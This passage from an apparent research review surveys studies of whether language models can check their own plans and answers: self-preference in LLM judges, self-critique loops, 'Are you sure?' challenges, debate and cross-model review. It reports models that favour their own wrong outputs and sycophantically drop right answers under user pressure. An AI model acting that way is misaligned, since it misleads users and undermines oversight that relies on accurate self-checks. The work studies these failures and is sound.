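AUROC here is the probability that the models rate a patch that passes the tests higher than one that fails. It was 0.99 at baseline, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the next turn. It fell because the models raised their scores for failing patches more than for passing ones.

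AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If the models had added two points to every patch's rating, AUROC would not have changed, and a user could have corrected for the leniency with a stricter threshold. A fall in AUROC means that no change of threshold can fully correct the ratings.

The bias was mostly limited to a model's own work. When a model rated another model's patches in the same-turn and next-turn formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of patches that the critic didn't write could therefore expect 0.99 and get 0.89 in use. This is an example of the risk Han warned about in testing critics on errors that the proposer didn't make.

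In a related test, models rated the security risk of patches in a new conversation, and telling them who wrote the patch had little effect. The average ratings stayed within about half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. So a user gains little by pretending that someone else wrote the plan, though moving it out of the conversation does help.

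Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before giving its rating and found no consistent effect on the bias. This may be compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no gap, because the errors Tsui tested were not the models' own. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias in rating code mostly disappears when the model didn't produce the work. Reasoning models may be good at catching an error inserted into their own turn but still be lenient about work they have just produced.

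The baseline of 0.99 also limits what we can conclude from these results about fresh contexts. The model could nearly always tell a failing patch from a working one, so there were almost no errors caused by missing knowledge, which would persist in a new conversation. On the medical questions that Jin and colleagues used, by contrast, the models accepted most of their own wrong answers even in a fresh context.

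### Self-preference and familiarity

An older line of research tests for *self-preference*, a model's tendency to choose its own answer over someone else's. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found it in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which compared summaries of news articles without being told who had written them. They suspected that each model favoured its own summaries because it recognised them. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and when further training made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better at this, their self-preference increased along with their accuracy.

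Such a correlation doesn't show that recognition is the cause. Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference for them on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set. Together with the results of Khullar and colleagues, this suggests that a stated author has at most a weak and unreliable influence.

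Familiarity may be a better explanation. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, based on the probability the model gives to each successive word. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by picking likely words. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that nearly all the models it tested gave higher ratings to texts with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written them. On this account, a judge favours its own output because it favours any text that resembles what it would write.

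A critic's bias toward familiar text is harder to fix than a bias toward its own work would be. If a model learned from its training data that backups are complete, a plan that assumes so will seem familiar to it, whoever wrote the plan. Hiding the author doesn't change that, and another model that learned from similar text may find the plan just as familiar.

Newer evidence suggests that familiarity is only part of the cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. Among the texts each judge found least surprising, self-preference still measured 1.48 for programming tasks (1 would mean no self-preference). It was only 1.03 for health questions, so familiarity could explain nearly all of the self-preference on those. Self-preference was also stronger when a judge correctly identified an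 output as its own. That fits the idea of Panickssery and colleagues, although a text that is very typical of a model may be both easier for the model to recognise and more likely to get a high grade from it.

### Whether the preference is earned

A model that gives better answers than its rivals ought to prefer its own. It is hard to say which of two news summaries is better, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct.

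But when its own answer was wrong and the other one was right, the same model still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true at once. Suppose a judge's own answers are right on 97 of 100 disputed questions and it always votes for itself. Then 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it misses all three of its errors. The first figure mostly reflects how good the model is at mathematics, so anyone assessing it as a critic needs the second.

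The 86% might be explained by the difficulty of the questions rather than by who wrote the answers. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may be bad at judging anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. They took questions that the judge had got wrong (or answered less well than a rival) and measured how strongly it favoured its own answer over the better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, measured again, and counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

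| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 33% | 38% | −5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The remainder was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. Some of these figures come from few examples, though (20 questions for Qwen2.5-72B). In the repeat of the news-summary experiment, self-preference disappeared.

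This is strong evidence that most self-preference isn't favouritism, but it doesn't show that self-critique is reliable. The control removes whatever also makes a judge accept other models' wrong answers, including false beliefs it shares with them. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers to factual questions 65% of the time. For someone relying on self-critique, all of those votes are failures of the check, even though the model would have accepted many of the same errors from another model.

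The same point helps explain why Jin and colleagues found such a large effect after their own adjustments, which apparently didn't account for whether the judge itself had failed the question. A model judging its own wrong answer has always failed the question, but it may know the answers to many questions that other models got wrong. The effect therefore probably includes missing knowledge as well as any favouritism. This combined effect is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to trust a model's check of its own work, but the control used by Roytburg and colleagues is better for finding out whether hiding the author would help.

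The two studies also differ in their findings on reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that models trained for long reasoning did so least often. When Roytburg and colleagues had ordinary models reason step by step and applied their control, the results were inconsistent, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models. Reasoning may make a judge better at hard questions in general, which would reduce how often it chooses its own wrong answers without changing the self-preference that remains after the control.

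There is less evidence on whether a model favours its siblings, the other models from the same developer. Chen, Wei and colleagues left this question open. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Khullar and colleagues, found that judges prefer models from their own family, but Roytburg and colleagues object that the method doesn't separate earned preference from harmful preference. A preference for siblings would fit with other results. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the size of self-preference depends on writing style and on data from the last stages of training, both of which siblings often share. None of this shows how many of a proposer's errors a sibling would miss. Measuring that would require a version of the control in which the judge compares a sibling's wrong answers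 with an unrelated model's wrong answers to the same questions.

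## Telling a model to attack its own plan: trials of self-critique and adversarial prompts

People usually have a model check its own plan without disguising who wrote it. They ask it to review the plan, or they tell it to doubt the plan, attack it or argue the other side. Such an instruction could make a same-model critic notice faults it would otherwise miss, but it could also just make the critic object more often, to sound and faulty plans alike.

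### Plans for stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test for planning programs. A robot hand has to rearrange blocks into given stacks, holding one block at a time and lifting only blocks with nothing on top. The problem states all the rules, so errors are mistakes in applying them. A program called VAL can carry out any proposed plan step by step and determine for certain whether it works.

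In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of these problems. For self-critique, GPT-4 checked each plan in a separate query and wrote feedback if it found a fault. The loop ended when the critic approved a plan or after 15 attempts. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with no critique, 55 with self-critique, and 88 when VAL checked the plans instead. In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong and rejected only one of the 55 that were right.

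This false acceptance rate of 84% overstates how often GPT-4 approved a wrong plan. The loop ended only when the critic approved a plan or the attempts ran out, so the rate leaves out almost every plan GPT-4 rejected. The loop averaged 3.48 attempts per problem, or 348 plans in total, and GPT-4 approved 92 of them. If nearly all the rejected plans were wrong, it approved only about 13% of the wrong plans it saw. But the user receives the approved plans, and 41% of those didn't work. Each new attempt is another chance for the proposer to make an error that the critic misses.

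Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the trial to other tasks. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with obscure names for the actions. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on 100 problems of each kind and the error rates of its verdicts. For the fresh attempts column, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, without feedback, until a reliable program approved an answer.

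| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Fresh attempts, reliable checker | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique failed because GPT-4 rejected almost every answer, including right ones, until the attempts ran out. In graph colouring, it approved 4.2% of the right answers and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Its critiques often cited connections that weren't in the graph. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

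As the proposer, GPT-4 made little use of detailed criticism, even when it was accurate. On every task except ordinary Blocksworld, it did better with 25 fresh attempts and a reliable checker than with a reliable checker's explanations. Most of the benefit came from a reliable verdict and enough attempts.

### A critic that works through every step

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from a similar loop, using models from October 2024.

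1. The model reads the rules, 16 solved examples and the problem, and writes a plan.
2. In a separate prompt, the same model gets the rules, the problem and the plan. For each action, it has to state the preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the new position of the blocks.
3. If it finds a fault, the plan and the critique go into the next planning prompt. The loop repeats up to ten times.

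In one example, the first plan picked up a block that had another on top of it, and the critic found this error at the ninth step. The second plan tried to move a different covered block. The third tried to lift a block from the table when that block was on top of another one. The critic caught both errors, and the fourth plan was correct.

The table gives results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot has to find its way through locked rooms. The last column shows results for the same loop with verdicts from VAL.

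| Problems | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

On Blocksworld with 3–5 blocks, self-critique also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, improved slightly on Logistics but not on Blocksworld.

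Much of the difference from the earlier trials comes from the instructions given to the critic. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt and ran each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. In every version, about 56% of the first plans were right. Critique with the full prompt raised accuracy to 79.5%. Accuracy was 74.4% without the definitions of the actions, and 64.0% when the three-part instruction for each action was also removed. A prompt that only asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step gave 57.5%, barely better than no critique. With this vague prompt, the model also approved plans sooner, after an average of 1.7 attempts instead of about three.

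Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model, did less well with the old critique templates from Stechly and colleagues. It went from 18.5% to 19.2% on problems in ordinary English and from 40.3% to 47.3% on problems in a formal planning language. The gains were larger when the prompts also called for step-by-step reasoning (20.3% to 29.7% and 39.2% to 65.0%, respectively).

Voting among critics also helped. Taking the majority verdict from five critiques of each plan raised accuracy from 79.7% to 84.6%. Using two critiques, and rejecting the plan if they disagreed, raised it to 84.5%. The second critique therefore caught some errors that the first had missed by chance, but three more added almost nothing.

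Bohnet and colleagues found that the critic given the detailed prompt very rarely rejected a correct plan, and that most of its remaining mistakes were false acceptances, so the prompt did more than make the critic stricter. The same model missed an error when asked for a careful evaluation but found it when it had to track the position of every block.

However, the planning prompt told the model to provide the plan and nothing else, so only the critic could work through the steps in writing. A proposer that wrote down the position of the blocks after each action might have avoided many of these errors. Models that reason at length before they answer can do this without being told, so a separate critique may help them less.

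The method is easy to apply to the database plan. The user would list "someone has tested the new server" as a precondition for switching off the old one, and the critic would find at step 3 that this precondition doesn't hold. The refunds are harder to catch, because a critic that shares the false belief would write "the new server contains all tables" after step 2 and carry on. A person who reads the critique would at least see the assumption written down.

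### Reasoning and factual questions

Early enthusiasm for self-correction on reasoning problems came partly from experiments that used the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise. The model revised only wrong answers, so it could never spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments with and without the key, using school math word problems and common-sense questions with five options each.

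| | GPT-3.5, mathematics | GPT-3.5, common sense | GPT-4, mathematics | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| Two rounds of self-correction | 74.7% | 41.8% | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| Self-correction with the answer key | 84.3% | 89.7% | 97.5% | 85.5% |

Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence that the model can critique its own answers. On the common-sense questions, a model told that its answer is wrong can try another option. Two random guesses among the remaining four would correct half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

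Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. It changed its answers more often on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in those questions often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

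They also tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. None raised accuracy above that of the first answer. The wording greatly affected how far accuracy fell, but the effect was not consistent. After one round, Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify and explain. On the common-sense questions, the second wording reduced accuracy more.

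A critique prompt can also seem to help because it contains instructions that the proposer should have had from the start. One earlier study reported that self-correction raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt and got 81.8% with no critique. Self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%. This objection applies less to the trials by Bohnet and colleagues, because their proposer was given the rules, though it was not told to track the blocks.

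Luo and colleagues measured how accurately models judge answers, whereas the studies above measured whether a critique improves the final answer. They had PaLM 2 models of several sizes judge answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions about common misconceptions. For each question they chose one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Larger models were better at judging their own answers in mathematics. On the questions about misconceptions, models of every size did about as well as guessing.

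Luo and colleagues suspect that the errors in mathematics are mostly slips and those about misconceptions mostly false beliefs. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it can't fully explain the results. The models were also poor at judging code. The largest PaLM 2 model judged only 54.1% of the programs correctly, probably because it is hard to tell whether a program works without running it. The test was also difficult because, for the mathematics and misconception questions, Luo and colleagues picked the wrong answer that the model gave most often, which tends to select repeated errors.

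Self-critique still improved voting slightly. Luo and colleagues collected 64 answers from the model to each school mathematics problem and, where the vote was close, had the model discard the answers it judged wrong before the count. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT, from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM 2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. On a test of 1,319 problems, these gains amount to about 7, 18 and 5 more correct answers. The critiques also required extra model calls, which could have generated more answers to vote on.

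### A test for new errors

We can test whether an adversarial prompt makes a critic more independent by comparing it with a neutral prompt on the same plans, all written by the model itself. Both critics should use the same amount of computation and reject the same share of correct plans. We then count the errors that the neutral critic missed but the adversarial critic caught, and compare that count with the number caught by a second run of the neutral critic. We need this baseline because some misses are random, so any rerun will catch a few.

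Suppose the model writes 800 right plans and 200 wrong ones. A neutral critic rejects 80 of the right plans and misses 40 of the wrong ones. An adversarial critic catches 24 of those 40 errors but rejects 240 of the right plans. The extra catches could come from the adversarial wording or simply from rejecting more plans. To help tell which, we could run the neutral critic again, made strict enough to reject 240 right plans as well. If it caught 22 of the 40 errors, the adversarial wording would account for only two of the extra catches, and the rest would come from rejecting more plans. If it caught only 6, the adversarial prompt would be finding faults of a different kind.

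An experimenter can adjust each critic's strictness by having it rate the plans and changing the rating required for approval. If a critic gives only verdicts, the experimenter can have it judge each plan several times and reject the plan after a certain number of objections.

The prompt comparison by Bohnet and colleagues comes fairly close to this test, although their prompts are detailed and not adversarial. The versions differ only in the critique prompt, VAL determines which plans are right, and false rejections are rare. But the better prompts also led to longer critiques and more rounds. And once one critic rejects a plan that another approves, the two no longer judge the same plans.

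### "Are you sure?"

The simplest adversarial prompt expresses doubt without giving a reason. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer questions from seven tasks, then challenged each answer in one of five ways. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

The first three columns of figures in the table come from the experiment. The last column is an estimate of how many wrong answers each challenge would overturn if all five overturned the same share of right answers, 24.8%. The estimate uses a standard model from psychology, which assumes that doubt about an answer follows a bell curve, with a higher average for wrong answers than for right ones. It also assumes that the wording of a challenge affects only how much doubt it takes for the AI to change its answer.

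| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers changed, at equal strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 | 35% |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 | 36% |
| A user with a PhD disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 | 37% |
| The user's teacher called it wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 | 35% |
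| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 | 38% |

The harshest challenge overturned nearly twice as many wrong answers as "Are you sure?", but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for how readily the models changed their answers. The wording affected that readiness but had almost no effect on how well the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over very different models and tasks.

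Under every challenge, the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so the changes carried some information about which answers were wrong. Accuracy still fell because most of the first answers were right. GPT-4's first answers were right 88.4% of the time, and it changed 10.4% of the right ones and 30.3% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would lose about 92 right ones and change about 35 wrong ones, some of them to another wrong answer.

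Laban and colleagues attribute the changes to *sycophancy*, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. The models apologised in 70% of the conversations where the user mentioned a teacher. Extra training on invented conversations of this kind reduced one small model's loss of accuracy by 60%, so the tendency depends partly on training and may be weaker in newer models.

This experiment comes closer than the others to the test for new errors, because it reports changes to right and wrong answers separately for each wording. Its totals don't show whether models that keep a wrong answer after one challenge give up the same answer after a different one. The raw conversations could probably show this, because the models always gave their most likely answer, so each answer was tested with all five challenges.

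Tsui's finding that adding "Wait" made models correct their errors doesn't contradict this, because Tsui's test contained no right answers to spoil.

### Devil's advocates

In a more elaborate design, the model plays several characters, usually all running on the same weights. One, often called the angel, proposes an answer. Another, the devil, has to disagree, and a third acts as judge. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested this design with GPT-3.5 on seven question sets and found that the final answers were less accurate than the angel's first answers. They attribute the drop to the devil's instructions, which require it to disagree even when the angel is right.

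They then varied how often they told the devil to agree. On a set of medical exam questions, more agreement improved accuracy by about 15%. On a larger medical test, telling the devil to agree 90% of the time moved the design from the worst of the methods compared to the best. More disagreement worked better on a set of arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

A devil that objects blindly would produce the same pattern. Suppose a question has two options, the angel is right with probability p, and the devil overturns a fraction d of the answers at random. The accuracy afterwards is

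p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d(1 − 2p).

If the devil's advocate disagrees without any insight into whether the first answer is right, more disagreement lowers accuracy when that answer is right more than half the time and raises it when it is right less than half the time. The best amount of disagreement then depends only on how often the first answer is wrong. Disagreement may also have made GPT-3.5 consider the less obvious reading of the puzzles. With only 50 puzzles and no separate count of good and bad objections, the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

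*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five multi-agent methods with a single answer that includes step-by-step reasoning, across four models and nine benchmarks. The angel-and-devil method was not significantly better than the single answer in any of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.9% with this method and 72.9% with the single answer. The method corrected many wrong answers but also reversed many right ones. Two gentler methods made fewer harmful changes and fewer corrections, as one would expect if the methods differ mainly in how often they object.

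In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), Li, Duan and colleagues tested the devil's advocate again, along with a cooperative debate in which three copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of text questions.

| Model | Single answer | Devil's advocate | Cooperative debate | Vote among five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 38.2% | 53.9% | 52.6% |
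| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 45.3% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 63.6% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 60.1% | 68.7% | 68.2% |

The devil's advocate did worse than a single answer with all five models. The loss was smallest for Qwen2.5 14B, and Li, Duan and colleagues think stronger models are better at resisting bad objections. But GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest scores, still lost six points. All five models are also small or old by current standards.

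The same study included a milder way to make copies of a model differ. One copy was told to reason step by step, one to start from general principles and one to write a program. On text questions, this too did worse than an ordinary vote with all five models. The different instructions did little to produce usefully different errors, just as rewording the question hardly changed the effective number of votes in Kohli's panels of judges.

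### Debate between copies of one model

In the table, cooperative debate scores an average of 0.6 points higher than voting, but the debaters wrote more answers than the five used in the vote. Huang and colleagues found that voting did better when both methods used the same number of answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the effect of voting separately from that of discussion. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the researchers recorded the majority answer before any discussion and again after several rounds of it. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B was right 72.1% of the time alone, 76.9% with a vote before discussion, and 73.8% with the best form of debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The debates required at least three times as many answers as the vote.

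The loss was most striking in arithmetic. Qwen2.5 7B alone was right 81.4% of the time, and a vote among five copies was right 99.0% of the time, so the copies' errors must have been well scattered. The majority was right only 76.0% of the time after two rounds in which every copy saw all the others' answers, and 67.0% after five rounds.

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why discussion doesn't help. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When it receives another copy's answer, it adds one to the weight of that answer. Suppose the weights add up to 10 and the right answer has 6 of them, so the copy is right with probability 0.6. It then receives five answers from copies with the same weights. On average three are right, so the new probability averages (6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before.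 In any one debate the probability moves up or down, but its expected value stays the same however long the debate lasts, which makes it a *martingale*.

After the debate, the average copy is as accurate as before, but the copies are more alike because they have all responded to the same answers. Their five answers therefore amount to fewer independent votes, which probably explains why a vote after the debate can do worse than a vote before it.

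The proof assumes that the copies count each other's answers and ignore the arguments. If a right argument were more persuasive than a wrong one, the expected probability of a correct answer would rise. The theorem therefore describes debate without effective critique and doesn't show that such critique is impossible. Zhang, Cui and colleagues give an example from an actual debate, in which three copies had to name the feeling of having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, the two switched to "laughter" and the one switched to "pleasure", so the majority answer changed although no copy had found a fault in either answer.

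Li, Duan and colleagues read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the debaters had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In 17, a debater had given the right answer, but it was not selected as the final one. Other designs may do better. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, found that most of the field uses one narrow design, in which every debater reads all the others' full answers and a vote decides the outcome. It also found that researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

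## Critics from another model: direct comparisons

A critic from a different model has different weights, so its blind spots may differ from the proposer's, but it may also be better or worse at checking in general. If a stronger model catches an error the proposer missed, a stronger version of the proposer might have caught it too.

If a critic from another model helps mainly because it has different blind spots, a user of the best available model should still ask a weaker one from another developer for a second opinion. But the best model may be its own best critic if the benefit comes mainly from the critic's ability.

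### Thirty-seven models check one another

Lu and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Each critic read a question and an answer that the prompt attributed to a student, reasoned step by step, and gave a verdict. Verifier gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked other models in its family, and largest when it checked models from other families. Among the newest models, the gain from self-checking was close to zero.

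Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Suppose a critic approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Keeping only the approved answers raises accuracy by 7.6 points if the proposer is right 90% of the time, and by 31.8 points if it is right half the time. When a strong model checks itself, the proposer is always strong, but its cross-family average includes proposers with as few as half a billion parameters. It would therefore seem to be a better critic of other families even if it had no blind spots.

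False acceptance is more informative because it depends only on the wrong answers. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Shared blind spots would explain this, but a strong model's few errors are also harder for anyone to spot, which would raise its false acceptance when it checks itself.

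Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions are. They used a separate small model to turn each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists for 132 pairs of models. The critic accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and across families. Across families, the verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. Unlike Goel and colleagues, they didn't adjust for accuracy. A weak model's solutions probably look least like a strong model's and also contain the most obvious errors, so similarity may partly reflect the proposer's ability.

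Also, some pairs counted as cross-family are related. The models labelled DeepSeek are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on text from its R1 model, but a DeepSeek critic judging a Qwen answer still counts as cross-family. Unrelated models may differ more than the averages suggest.

### Models that already check themselves

The study also compared Qwen models before and after training to reason at length. The training made them much better at solving problems, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking. They became more useful as critics of models from other families.

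Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also gained least from a further self-check, possibly because the first check had already removed the errors they could catch.

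This is plausible, but it rests on four model families, and the two that check themselves are also more accurate, so they have less room to gain. No model in the study has more than 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for the largest models.

Critics helped less outside logic puzzles and school mathematics. Checking the answer to a common-sense or science question takes much the same knowledge as answering it, and the obvious way to check a matrix product is to calculate it again. For knowledge questions, an outside critic is useful mainly if it has information the proposer lacks. No model learned in training that a particular shop's backup job skips the refunds table, so a critic from another developer can at best be more likely to raise the question of what the backup covers.

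### Two reviews of the same document

Song tested a more everyday kind of review, in which the critic lists the faults in a whole document. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The reviewers were Opus 4.6 itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten conditions varied the reviewer, what it could see and whether it had already reviewed the document. Each document was reviewed three times under each condition, for a total of 900 sessions.

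Song scores a review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors the review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and a fresh session of Opus scored 28.6%, which is not a significant difference. Combining two reviews had a larger effect. The table shows how many planted errors at least one of the two reviews found. The last two rows exclude one document because a GPT-5.4 session failed on it.

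| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus once, GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus once, GPT-5.4 once | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair did significantly better than two Opus reviews (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points), but its advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not significant (−2.1 to 10.3 points). So a user with access to GPT-5.4 might have done about as well by running it twice.

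Luck also affected the 14-point gain. Opus found 56 errors in its first run, but only 37 and 29 in the other two. A second Opus review therefore added 8 errors to the first, while GPT-5.4 found 64 and added 29. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Mixed pairs still found more errors, but the published comparison uses the highest figure from each range.

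Opus and GPT-5.4 missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. They found 35 errors in common and missed 65 in common (φ = 0.31). Together they found 85, whereas two independent reviewers with the same individual success rates would have found about 96. Song also measures overlap by dividing the number of errors both reviews found by the number at least one found. This overlap averaged 52% to 62% for two sessions of the same model and 37% to 46% for a session of Opus and one of an outside model. It was 60% for an Opus review in the original conversation and one in a fresh session, so starting afresh hardly changed which errors Opus noticed.

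*Gym-Anything (2026)* gives a small example of why reviews by a different model should be compared with a second review by the same model. One model set up practice tasks in a piece of software, then both it and a different model audited the result. Both found that no step loaded the data the tasks relied on. The different model also found three smaller problems, including a file in a different folder from the one named in the instructions. The first model might have found these too in a second audit.

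### Code, tutorials and a weaker reviewer

In Song's experiment, the best reviewer depended on the type of document. On code, fresh Opus sessions scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On tutorials, Opus scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%, and all six conditions with a different model as reviewer did better than all four with the same model. Opus had written the code, and Song suggests that it therefore shares the author's understanding of programming patterns, while a different model brings different expectations to prose.

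The result may have a more mundane cause in the scoring program, which credits a finding if the line number matches or if enough keywords match the Korean description of the error. In the first run, Opus wrote 20 of its 30 fresh reviews in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean. Writing in English would matter little for code, where a reviewer can give line numbers, but Opus could lose credit for correct findings in tutorials.

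Asking Opus to review the document again in the same conversation lowered its score to 21.7%. Only this condition differed significantly from a fresh Opus review. The drop is partly due to the prompt, which told Opus to concentrate on parts it hadn't yet criticised, leaving fewer and harder errors to find. Still, 21.0% of the findings in the second pass matched a planted error, compared with 26.2% in the first.

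A weak outside reviewer did no better than the proposer. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20.0% of the planted errors when it saw the original request and 23.9% when it didn't, while a fresh Opus session found 27.1%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer to the mixed pair raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The study has serious flaws, most of which Song reports. The Opus reviews survive only as transcriptions made by the session that ran them. Song discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Nobody checked the scoring program by hand, and Song had no co-author to check the design or the records.

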